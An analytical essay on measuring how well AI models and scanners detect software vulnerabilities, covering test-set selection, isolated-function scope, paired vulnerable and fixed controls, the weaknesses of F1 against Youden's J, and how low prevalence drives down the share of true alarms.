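A function-level test measures only the middle rate. A would score 90% and B 60%, so a buyer who relied on the test would choose A, even though it finds fewer flaws.

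The formula is exact only if each rate is measured on the flaws that survived the previous stage. Rates from separate studies may not multiply correctly, because the flaws that are easy to reach may also be easy to recognise. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious, and a system reaches 80% of those and recognises 95% of the ones it reaches. The other half are subtle, and it reaches 20% of those and recognises 30% of the ones it reaches. Overall it reaches 50% of the flaws, and it would recognise 62.5% in a test that handed it every vulnerable function. Multiplying these two rates gives 31%, but the system actually reaches and recognises 41% of the flaws, because most of the flaws it reaches are obvious.

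Clearbluejar's re-runs give some idea of the last two rates for the FreeBSD overflow. Gemma recognised it nearly every time, but gpt-oss-20b's triage rounds kept the finding in only 11 of 14 repeats, so that model's sensitivity to this flaw would be about 79% even if the earlier stages never failed. Stronger models can also lose real flaws in triage. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* reports tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing. Mythos rejected false positives better than earlier models did, but it sometimes rejected true positives because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria.

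Fort describes AISLE's function-level results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. That is reasonable for a flaw like the FreeBSD overflow, which is visible within the function once the reader knows where the length comes from. It does not hold for every flaw, because a function alone can contain too little information to reveal one. Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, give an example from libvirt, a program that manages virtual machines. One of its functions changes a timeout setting. Every line of the function is correct, but it lacks a check that would turn away users with read-only access. A reader can tell that the check belongs there only by looking at how similar functions in libvirt behave.

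Their system, Antaeus, first ranks a project's functions using only their names, inputs and the other functions they call. It then gives the model each promising function, along with the code it depends on and a summary of what the whole program is meant to protect. It found 20 known flaws of this kind in 35 projects with Claude Opus 4.7, and 14 with GPT-5.4. A test on isolated functions could understate how many flaws like these a good system would find.

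### Flaws that one of the models had found

The Mythos dispute has a second selection problem, which would remain even if every model had searched a full codebase. The test cases were flaws that Mythos had found, so its sensitivity on them is 100% by construction, and any other model can at best equal that. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* questioned whether an earlier Claude model had found the FreeBSD flaw first, but went on to report confirmation that Mythos had found it.

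If two models each find 50 of a program's 100 flaws, with 25 in common, they are equally sensitive. But on a test set made from the first model's findings, the first scores 100% and the second 50%, and on a set made from the second model's findings, the scores are reversed. The misses that Semgrep recorded therefore cannot measure how much better Mythos is, because a test set of Mythos's findings excludes any flaws that Mythos missed but the other models would have caught.

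The 100% is also not a success rate per attempt. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only with "full hindsight", since nobody could have known which of about a thousand runs would succeed. A fair comparison with Semgrep's models would require Mythos's hit rate over eight fresh runs on the same file.

Carlini and colleagues used unknown vulnerabilities partly because a model may remember published ones. This avoids the memory problem for the model that discovers the vulnerabilities, but makes them a poor test set for comparing that model with others.

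The comparison looks very different when another party supplies the cases. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a security advisory in April credited AISLE with five issues and Anthropic with one of the same five. On a test set made of those issues, AISLE would score 100% and Anthropic 20%. AISLE also scanned FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it, so a test set made from AISLE's FreeBSD findings would presumably contain few of the flaws that Mythos had caught.

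Mythos scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after other AI scanners had reportedly checked the code. Epoch AI reports that the Mythos scan turned up one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. Few of the flaws that such tools can find may have been left by then, so the result is weak evidence of how many Mythos would catch in code that nobody had scanned.

AISLE's scanner tests also have selection effects, which the company discloses. It tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws that its main system had found, reliably detected only a handful, and presented the one it detected most reliably. Six models found that flaw in 11 of 18 runs, and they would have found a typical flaw among the 15 less often. AISLE also reports that the same models detected a 26-year-old FreeBSD bug in 17 of 19 runs. But the scanner had discovered that bug using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's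 cheapest model, so AISLE already knew that a small model could find it.

### Whether a search system can supply the narrow view

Fort replies to the complaint about isolated functions by arguing that a well-designed search system produces such narrow context by itself. Both AISLE's system and Anthropic's direct a model to a small piece of code before asking for a verdict. Vidoc's result supports Fort's argument, because the model chose the chunks and still found the FreeBSD flaw every time. Semgrep's conclusion is also closer to AISLE's than its headline suggests, since it recommends using conventional software to find suspicious places and then asking a model about each one.

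The reply works for reaching the code, because a scanner can show the model everything, one piece at a time, which raises the first rate in the formula to nearly 100%. Hints are harder to supply automatically, because that requires identifying in advance which function needs a remark about wraparound. A scanner can add general advice to every prompt, as AISLE's does, but the same advice then also accompanies thousands of harmless functions.

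Giving the model code already known to be vulnerable shifts the difficulty to avoiding false alarms. Three models appear in both Fort's function test and AISLE's scanner test: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B. Given only the function, they were right in 9 of 9 runs on the vulnerable version and 5 of 9 on the repaired one. Through the scanner, which read the whole file, they were right in 6 of 9 and 8 of 9. Youden's J is 0.56 in both tests. Keeping J level on a much larger piece of code is a good result, but the scanner's higher specificity came with lower sensitivity. A run on the repaired file also counted as right if the scanner did not report this particular flaw, even if it raised false alarms elsewhere in the file.

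AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings survived triage, and staff closely reviewed only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Maintainers confirmed some new bugs, so the method does find real ones. AISLE does not report whether the overflow that Mythos found was among the findings that survived triage, or whether it ranked high enough for staff to review it. That information would help show whether the "eight out of eight" result carries over to a real search. The closest available evidence comes from clearbluejar's scans of a single subsystem, where the flaw was missing from both first lists.

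Some readers have treated the connection as established. Schneier writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, but he does not mention in that sentence that AISLE had picked out the code for the models.

To settle the dispute, someone would have to run Mythos and a cheap scanner over the same codebases, on the same budget, before anyone knew where the flaws were. Reviewers would then count the real flaws and false alarms in each system's reports, without knowing which system had written them. This would show which system finds more flaws for the money, but not either one's sensitivity, because the flaws both missed would remain unknown.

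Only partial versions of such a comparison exist. In XBOW's tests with a fixed number of tokens, Mythos found more web vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 but fewer than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI concluded in June 2026 that it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. It added that scores were already close to the maximum on every benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

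### Repeated runs on one Linux flaw

A year earlier, the security researcher Sean Heelan had measured the effect of scope with a bug that no model had selected. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a bug he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The bug is that ksmbd can keep using a piece of memory after freeing it during login. Heelan wanted to know how OpenAI's o3 would perform inside an automated scanner, so he gave it only code that a scanner could have selected by a fixed rule: the code for one type of request, the functions that code calls, down to three levels, and the routines that receive and dispatch requests. This came to about 3,300 lines.

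O3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false positives, but the three figures total 102, so at least one is slightly off. He then gave o3 the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and it found the bug in 1 of 100 runs. The eightfold drop is a rough estimate because there were so few successes, but a difference this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal.

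Even the narrower test relied partly on hindsight. Heelan chose three levels because understanding this bug required code that deep, and he told o3 to look for this class of bug. A scanner would need one depth and one set of instructions for all the flaws the code might contain.

A low success rate per run matters less if the system can try many times. At 8% per run, 28 independent runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 1%, the same chance takes about 230 runs, each giving the model nearly four times as much text to read. The narrow search would have to repeat its 28 runs for every other type of request, which reduces its advantage. "The model found the bug" could describe either case, so a detection result means little without the number of attempts. Someone also has to read the output, and Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

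In one of the wider runs, o3 also reported a similar bug in the code for logging off. Heelan had not known about this bug, and it turned out to be real. A score based only on the known bug would have counted the report as a false positive. Known-positive evaluations can therefore overstate a detector's sensitivity and, unless someone checks the unexpected findings, also understate its precision.

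### OpenAI's recall figure for Aardvark

Aardvark, a security agent that OpenAI introduced in 2025, had to search whole repositories, so its test covered more of the task than AISLE's did. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the agent identified 92% of "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in a set of "golden" repositories, and presents this as evidence of high recall and real-world effectiveness. The announcement does not report how many flaws the test included, how OpenAI chose them, or how many false alarms Aardvark raised.

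It also does not give the share of flaws that were planted. If 80% were planted and Aardvark found all of them, then its overall recall of 92% means it found only 60% of the real ones (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%). If the planted flaws were harder to find, its recall on real ones would have been above 92%. An evaluator who plants flaws knows where they are without relying on earlier discoveries, but a planted flaw may be more or less conspicuous than one a programmer made by accident.

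Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits (sets of changes to code) in 30 days of actual use and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. False positive rates fell by more than half during the trial, but OpenAI does not give the starting rates.

These figures cannot confirm the 92% because they count only what the tool reported, and nobody knows how many flaws it missed. About 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, according to the Aardvark announcement, but that rate is not a reliable basis for estimating the total. It would imply about 14,400 bugs in 1.2 million commits, and the 11,353 findings would be 79% of them. However, most bugs are not serious vulnerabilities, some of the findings may be false, and the 1.2% may come from quite different projects.

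Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports the company's latest total and adds that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. The total is strong evidence that the model can find real vulnerabilities in real code, which no test on isolated functions could establish. As with the earlier count, however, the share of the kernel's flaws that the model found is unknown.

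## How the choice of harmless examples changes the score

AISLE's repeat test added one harmless example, the repaired FreeBSD function, and the models flagged it in 12 of 18 runs. A benchmark needs many such controls. Its builders can leave them out, or they can use easy or unrelated code, ordinary code from the same projects as the flaws, or the fixed version of each vulnerable function.

| Controls | Effect on measured specificity | Main problem |
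|---|---|---|
| None | No figure at all | A model that flags everything gets a perfect score |
| Easy or unrelated code | Usually too high | Models can succeed without understanding the flaw |
| Ordinary code from the same project | Closest to the field, if the sample is representative | Some controls may contain unknown flaws |
| Fixed version of each vulnerable function | Usually too low for the field | The two versions may differ by only a line or two |

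Benchmarks that lack harmless versions of their test cases are still common. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) lists several security benchmarks that never score a model on patched code, including VulnGym, which has 408 tasks.

*Patch2Vuln* (2026) shows how little a few easy controls can establish. It tested an agent that compares two versions of a compiled Linux program to identify the vulnerability the update fixed. The five controls were programs with no security fix to find, and the agent correctly reported no vulnerability in any of them. But in two of the five, the old and new files were identical, so the agent had no change to misread. With five correct results out of five, the 95% confidence interval for specificity extends down to 48%. For the three harder controls alone, it extends down to 29%.

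Ordinary code is more realistic, but nobody has confirmed that it is safe. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) describes VulSpot, a dataset of more than 500,000 functions. Over 90% of the functions it labels harmless are neighbours of a vulnerable function and were not changed by the security fix. If one of them has an undiscovered flaw, finding it counts as a false positive and missing it counts as a correct answer.

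Some fixed versions are mislabeled too. In VulSpot's C and C++ pairs, 9% of the fixed functions later needed another security patch. If a benchmark labeled every fixed function safe, a perfect detector would have a measured specificity of 91%. Fixed versions are also hard to tell from the originals, since the median fix changes two statements.

### The same detectors with two kinds of control

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset that allows a direct comparison between ordinary code and fixed versions of vulnerable code as harmless examples. It contains 6,968 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 228,800 harmless ones, most of them unchanged functions from the same commits as the security fixes. Ding and colleagues trained five code models on the older part of the dataset and tested them on the newest tenth. They also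 tested the models on pairs from that tenth, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, sharing at least 80% of their text.

The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the five models flagged between 0.6% and 1.1% of all the harmless functions. The same models flagged between 9.4% and 14.2% of the fixed versions. UniXcoder, a model with 125 million parameters, is typical:

| Controls for UniXcoder | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
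|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless functions, mostly unchanged code | 16.0% | 99.1% | 0.15 |
| Fixed versions only | 13.7% | 86.7% | 0.004 |

Sensitivity barely changes, because most of the vulnerable functions are the same in both tests. With ordinary controls, UniXcoder is about 17 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a harmless one. When the controls are fixed versions of vulnerable functions, it flags both at about the same rate. UniXcoder can therefore identify the kind of function that tends to have flaws, but it can't distinguish functions that still have the flaw from those where it has been fixed.

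### Shortcuts and missing context

A detector might recognise a vulnerable function by what makes its code risky, or by a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the flaw. For example, if most of the vulnerable functions come from a few projects, a detector can score well by learning those projects' variable names.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) tested how well a classifier could score using shortcuts. They trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word appears in a function. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.86 on BigVul, a popular dataset, compared to 0.96 for the best published detector. On Devign, another popular dataset, it scored 0.62 against 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11 against 0.48, so not every dataset is so easy to exploit.

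These results show that a detector can score high using little more than word counts, but they do not prove that the published detectors work this way. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) offers some further evidence that detectors rely on shortcuts. UniXcoder trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on other BigVul functions but 0.519 on an independent benchmark. Shortcuts would produce a drop like this, although the independent benchmark also has a different mix of flaws and some synthetic code, which could also contribute.

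Risse and colleagues also tested whether people could judge these functions in isolation. Two researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions that the three datasets label as vulnerable. They confirmed a vulnerability in 151, and needed information from outside the function to be certain of each one. For example, one function crashes if its caller passes zero as a divisor, but you can't tell from the function alone whether any caller can do that. The researchers then tried to invent a context that would make each of 90 functions labeled as secure vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

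That standard is strict because it requires certainty. A function that divides without checking for zero is still more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks, so an expert who saw only the function could do better than chance. But the finding limits how high anyone should expect scores to go, and it means some "wrong" answers are reasonable guesses about code the model could not see.

Using fixed versions of vulnerable functions as controls removes many shortcuts, since both functions in a pair come from the same project and contain almost the same code. For this reason, *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) leaves out unrelated harmless code.

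### What 68 models did with paired functions

Ding and colleagues sorted the results for each pair into four outcomes. A model can get both functions right, flag both, clear both, or clear the vulnerable function and flag the fixed one. Several later benchmarks adopted this paired test, but many papers still report F1, which treats the two functions as unrelated items.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) compared the two ways of scoring in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They tested seven models, accessed through companies' servers, on functions from six sets of pairs. Four sets supplied 200 pairs each, one supplied 33, and the sixth was a sample of 1,000 from a pool of 5,705 that they had assembled. They also tested 61 open models, with between 1.5 and 36 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 pairs. Every model saw one function at a time, with the same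 prompt and no tools, and had to begin its answer with a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk submitted each function three times and took the majority verdict.

Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions. Its correlation with the share of pairs the model got right was only +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to +0.46. F1 therefore mostly measured how readily a model flags functions.

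The arithmetic of F1 explains much of this. Suppose a benchmark has 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 fixed versions, and a model flags all 200. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

A model that flags each function at random with probability p has a recall of p and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + 2p). Its F1 rises as p increases, even though its verdicts never depend on the code.

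DeepHat, an open model tuned for security work, flagged both functions in 99.3% of the 1,000 pairs but had the same F1 as Grok 4.3, the best of the seven models at telling the two versions apart.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 | Right minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 | 0.158 |
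| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 | 0.068 |
| DeepHat | 0.5% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.667 | 0.003 |

### The net score is Youden's J

Cichoń and Dmitruk call the last column the net score. It equals Youden's J, provided that every pair has two verdicts. A model flags the vulnerable function when it gets both right or flags both, and it clears the fixed function when it gets both right or clears both. So

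sensitivity = right + both flagged

specificity = right + both cleared

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × right + both flagged + both cleared − 1

The four outcomes add up to 1, so both flagged plus both cleared equals 1 − right − reversed. Substituting this gives

J = right − reversed

For Opus 4.8, sensitivity is 0.177 + 0.533 = 0.710 and specificity is 0.177 + 0.271 = 0.448. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives a J of 0.158, the same as 0.177 − 0.019. If some answers contain no clear verdict, the two calculations can differ slightly unless incomplete pairs are dropped first.

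The share of pairs a model gets right is a poor measure without the share it reverses. A coin toss gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models do, but it also reverses 25%, so its J is zero. On the pooled sample, the small Qwen3 8B gets more pairs right than Opus 4.8, but it reverses about six times as many and has a lower J.

This changes how to interpret a well-known result from the PrimeVul paper. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right, while random guessing got 22.7%, and Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing. But GPT-4 reversed the labels in only 8.3% of pairs, while random guessing reversed them in 24.7%. GPT-4's J was therefore about 0.05, which is still very poor but not worse than the −0.02 for guessing.

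For 37 of the 68 models in the newer study, the 95% interval for J includes zero. All 37 are open models, and some flag almost everything while others flag almost nothing. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on J is at most about 0.04, so any ability these models have to tell the versions apart in this set-up must be small. The other 31 models also have low J values, none above 0.22.

The 37 models do not guess at random, however. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than they would if the verdicts were independent. The models seem to respond to the text that the two versions share, and the fix seldom changes their answer. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) reports a similar result for Linux kernel flaws, where the best detection score was 52.1%, 2.1 points above chance. Fine-tuning on such data changed how many functions the models flagged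 but did not make them better at telling which were vulnerable.

Misread answers and a tight output limit seem unlikely to explain the low scores. When Cichoń and Dmitruk had other models read the full answers and judge what each one concluded, the median change in the share of pairs that models got right was 0.001. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens changed its share by 0.02, which was within the noise. They did not vary the prompt or measure how well human experts would do on the same pairs, and all the functions were in C or C++.

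### Whether the models could do better

The function text contains more information than the models' verdicts reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick the vulnerable function in each pair. For six of the open models, the probe was right about 81% of the time, while the models' own verdicts ranked the pair correctly 50% to 57% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses.

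Some of that success comes from another shortcut. Fixes usually add code, making the fixed version longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always calling the shorter function vulnerable would beat the probe. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probe was still right 78% of the time (the median across 67 models), while a classifier based on word frequencies was right 64% of the time. But on 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the probe's median accuracy was only 55%. It had probably learned to notice added code such as a safety check. Choosing between two functions is also easier than judging one alone, so 78% is not an estimate of the accuracy a better prompt would produce.

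Giving models access to the surrounding code may help more. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, tested three models on 100 pairs of Python functions, first with the function alone and then with a second, cheaper model that fetched code from the repository on request. J rose for all three:

| Model | J, function alone | J, with the repository |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
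| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

With 100 pairs, each J has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so only DeepSeek's gain is clearly more than noise. Tools alone were not enough. When DeepSeek had to search the repository without the second model, it flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions and 64% of the fixed ones, for a J of 0.09.

Sun and Meng also had another model compare each explanation to the documented flaw. By this check, 55% of DeepSeek's correct detections with the repository came with a wrong explanation. These detections still count fully toward J, so even a paired test can overstate how well a model understands the flaws it flags.

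### Why fixed versions can make a detector look worse than it is

Fixed functions are a small part of any codebase. They lower specificity in the same way as the controls in the invented clinic who all had a condition that mimics the disease. UniXcoder raised false alarms on 13.3% of fixed versions but on 0.9% of PrimeVul's harmless functions as a whole. Using the first figure to predict its false alarms across a project would give about 15 times too many.

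The same could be true of Opus 4.8. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured its specificity of 44.8% only on functions that had recently been vulnerable, so we can't conclude that it would flag more than half of the functions in an ordinary program. Its specificity on ordinary code could be much higher, and testing that requires controls from ordinary code. The share of its alarms that would be real also depends on how rare flaws are.

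The paired figure is useful to a team that reruns a scanner after a repair, because fixed functions are the right control for testing whether the alarm stops. Many programs also contain functions that perform dangerous operations with the proper checks in place, and a detector that ignores the checks will raise false alarms on those too. How closely field specificity matches the paired figure depends on how common such functions are.

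Paired benchmarks also differ in the spectrum of examples they include, so their results may differ too. Given only the function, GPT-5.2 cleared 75% of the fixed functions in Sun and Meng's Python set but only 16% in Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled set. It flagged 42% of the vulnerable functions in the first set and 93% in the second. The prompts and programming languages also differed, and either could have affected how often the model flagged functions. J varied less, at 0.17 in the first set and 0.09 in the second.

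The choice of projects also affects the score. The Linux kernel project has published thousands of vulnerabilities a year since 2024, and Ouchebara and Dupont found that the kernel now supplies about 75% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in VulSpot. A paired benchmark drawn from such data without adjustment would mostly measure performance on kernel code.

Specificity also depends on how much code counts as one control. Priyanshu and colleagues gave agents 500 tasks drawn from 290 repositories. In each task, they gave an agent the whole repository as it stood before and after a security fix, named a type of weakness, and asked for the files that contained it. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was best at finding the right files, but it correctly reported nothing in only 27.9% of the fixed repositories. GPT-5 Nano did so in 86.8%, largely because it seldom found anything in the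 vulnerable repositories either.

The 27.9% is measured on whole repositories, so it can't be compared with a specificity measured on single functions. A detector that independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on each file would report nothing in only 37% of repositories with 1,000 files. Priyanshu and colleagues also count any reported file in a fixed repository as a false alarm, even though the repository may contain other flaws of the same type, so some of the reports that lowered GPT-5.5's score could have identified real flaws.

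## How rarity changes what an alarm means

Almost all the functions in a real program are safe, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still raise more false alarms than true ones. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the detector's sensitivity s, its specificity c, and the prevalence p of vulnerable functions. Out of N functions, the detector rightly flags s × p × N and wrongly flags (1 − c) × (1 − p) × N. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

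positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a balanced benchmark of 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 safe functions, it raises 900 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are true. Now suppose it scans a program with 100,000 functions, of which one in 1,000 is vulnerable. It flags 90 of the 100 vulnerable functions and 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 10,080 alarms, or 0.9%, are true.

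Greater sensitivity would hardly help, since catching all 100 flaws would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 safe functions, which requires a specificity of about 99.91%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagines a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000, only 2% would be true. Axelsson also cites research on operators at places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings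 are false.

Common benchmark scores hide this problem. Ding and colleagues point out that a detector can be very accurate by never raising an alarm. If one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, that detector is right 99.9% of the time. They propose tuning each detector to a fixed false positive rate, such as 0.5%, and reporting the share of flaws it misses. This is a better score, but a 0.5% false positive rate still produces many false alarms. If one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, a detector that met this limit and caught 90% of flaws would have a predictive value of 15%.

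F1 rewards a model for flagging freely, and it also changes with prevalence. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 2,740 Java samples, about half of them vulnerable. The model flagged 83% of the vulnerable samples and 76% of the others, which gave it an F1 of 0.65. At those rates, if one function in 1,000 were vulnerable, a flag would raise the probability of a flaw from 0.10% to 0.11%, and F1 would be about 0.002.

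### How rare vulnerable functions are

One in 1,000 is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, and nobody knows the true figure. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models*, came closer than most by counting known vulnerabilities. They collected the full source code behind 270 published vulnerabilities and found that these affected 0.008% of all functions in Java, 0.009% in C and 0.18% in Python. In five datasets that researchers often use as benchmarks, the share ranges from 4.5% to 9.2%, because those datasets keep only functions from files that a security fix changed.

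| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Predictive value at 90% sensitivity and specificity | Specificity needed for half of alarms to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 90% | 10% |
| 9.2% (highest of the five datasets) | 48% | 90.9% |
| 4.5% (lowest of the five datasets) | 30% | 95.8% |
| 0.18% (known flaws, Python) | 1.6% | 99.84% |
| 0.1% (the assumption above) | 0.9% | 99.91% |
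| 0.009% (known flaws, C) | 0.08% | 99.992% |

The counts from whole repositories are probably too low because they include undiscovered flaws as safe code. If the C projects had ten undiscovered vulnerable functions for each known one, their prevalence would be about 0.1%. Two choices push the counts up. The data includes only projects with a published flaw, and for Python, Zhou and colleagues labeled every function that a fix had changed as vulnerable. The C data also has about 14,000 functions for each published vulnerability, compared with about 3,200 in the Python data, which explains part of the gap in prevalence between them. One in 1,000 is therefore a reasonable assumption, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for a particular program.

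A scanner's low alarm rate limits the number of false alarms, but not their share of all alarms. OpenAI reports that Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits and made 792 critical findings, with critical issues in under 0.1% of commits, and presents this low rate as evidence that the tool keeps noise low. If only one commit in 10,000 introduced a critical flaw, the scanned commits would contain about 120 such flaws, and most of the 792 findings would be false.

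### Why adjusting for prevalence is not enough

The calculation so far changes the prevalence but holds sensitivity and specificity constant, which introductions to the subject often allow. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, calls the two measures "inherently stable" for practical purposes, while noting that they can vary with prevalence. They are stable if the only change is the number of safe items of the same kind. In practice, a population with fewer positives often has different kinds of positives and negatives.

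Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, measured how test accuracy varied with prevalence across 6,909 studies of medical tests. They left out case-control studies, in which the investigators set the prevalence. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high, but the odds that it was correctly negative for a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, which Murad and colleagues cite, also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Some of the changes it found were as large as 40 percentage points.

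Prevalence does not cause these differences by itself. Murad and colleagues suggest that it is partly a proxy for disease severity. Usher-Smith and colleagues add that referral has an effect, so a test that moves from a specialist's clinic to general screening will typically lose sensitivity and gain specificity.

These changes in sensitivity and specificity can matter as much as a moderate error in the prevalence. Suppose the detector's 90% sensitivity and specificity were measured in a high-prevalence setting, and that both changed with prevalence according to the average medical pattern. In a low-prevalence setting, its sensitivity would be 86% and its specificity 95%. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, its positive predictive value would be 1.7%, almost double the 0.9% obtained by adjusting the prevalence alone.

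Code could follow the same pattern for specificity, since UniXcoder raised far fewer false alarms on ordinary functions than on recently repaired ones. Sensitivity may fall much further than in medicine, because flaws become rare partly because people find and fix the easy ones. If a program has 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones, a detector that catches 95% of the obvious flaws and 30% of the subtle ones has a sensitivity of 82%. If developers repair 75 of the obvious flaws, most of the 25 that remain are subtle, and the detector's sensitivity falls to 43%. With 100 false alarms in each scan, the predictive value, or the share of alarms that are real flaws, drops from 45% to 10%. Someone who adjusted only for the lower prevalence would have predicted 17%.

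### What happened on whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested eleven tools on whole projects. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Five were research systems that combine a language model with a fixed procedure for analyzing code, and four were conventional scanners. The researchers first ran the tools on projects with known flaws, then on the current versions of 24 live projects or parts of projects, including several parts of Linux.

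The two agents each searched for the 110 known flaws in C and C++, for 220 trials in total. They found the flaw in 131 trials, a recall of 59.55%, and raised 407 warnings, for a precision of 32.19%. That precision does not describe a search of ordinary code. The researchers counted a warning as false only if it involved a file known to be vulnerable and did not match the known flaw. The precision could be too high because warnings about other files were ignored, or too low because warnings about real but unknown flaws in the vulnerable files counted as false.

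On the live projects, the researchers could estimate the share of warnings that were false, but they could not estimate recall. They sampled up to 300 warnings from each tool on each project, and 5,896 of the 6,442 sampled warnings (92%) were false. The table gives the rate for each tool, using the GPT-5.4 version of each research system.

| Tool | False warnings, C and C++ | False warnings, Java |
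|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9% of 22 | 32% of 22 |
| Claude Code | 74% of 54 | 82% of 77 |
| RepoAudit (research system) | 95% of 414 | – |
| KNighter (research system) | 96% of 270 | – |
| IRIS (research system) | – | 79% of 268 |
| INFERROI (research system) | – | 96% of 352 |
| LLMDFA (research system) | – | 100% of 10 |
| CodeQL (conventional) | 86% of 729 | 77% of 100 |
| Semgrep (conventional) | 100% of 40 | 93% of 329 |
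| Clang Static Analyzer (conventional) | 86% of 345 | – |
| SpotBugs (conventional) | – | 86% of 631 |

The overall figure of 92% mostly reflects the noisiest tools, because they supplied most of the sample. The two agents raised only 175 of the 6,442 warnings, and 64% of those 175 were false. Precision also did not always drop when the tools moved to live code. For C and C++, Claude Code's precision was about 26% in both tests, and Codex's rose from 40% to 91%. The two tests counted false alarms differently, so the rise does not show that Codex is better on live projects.

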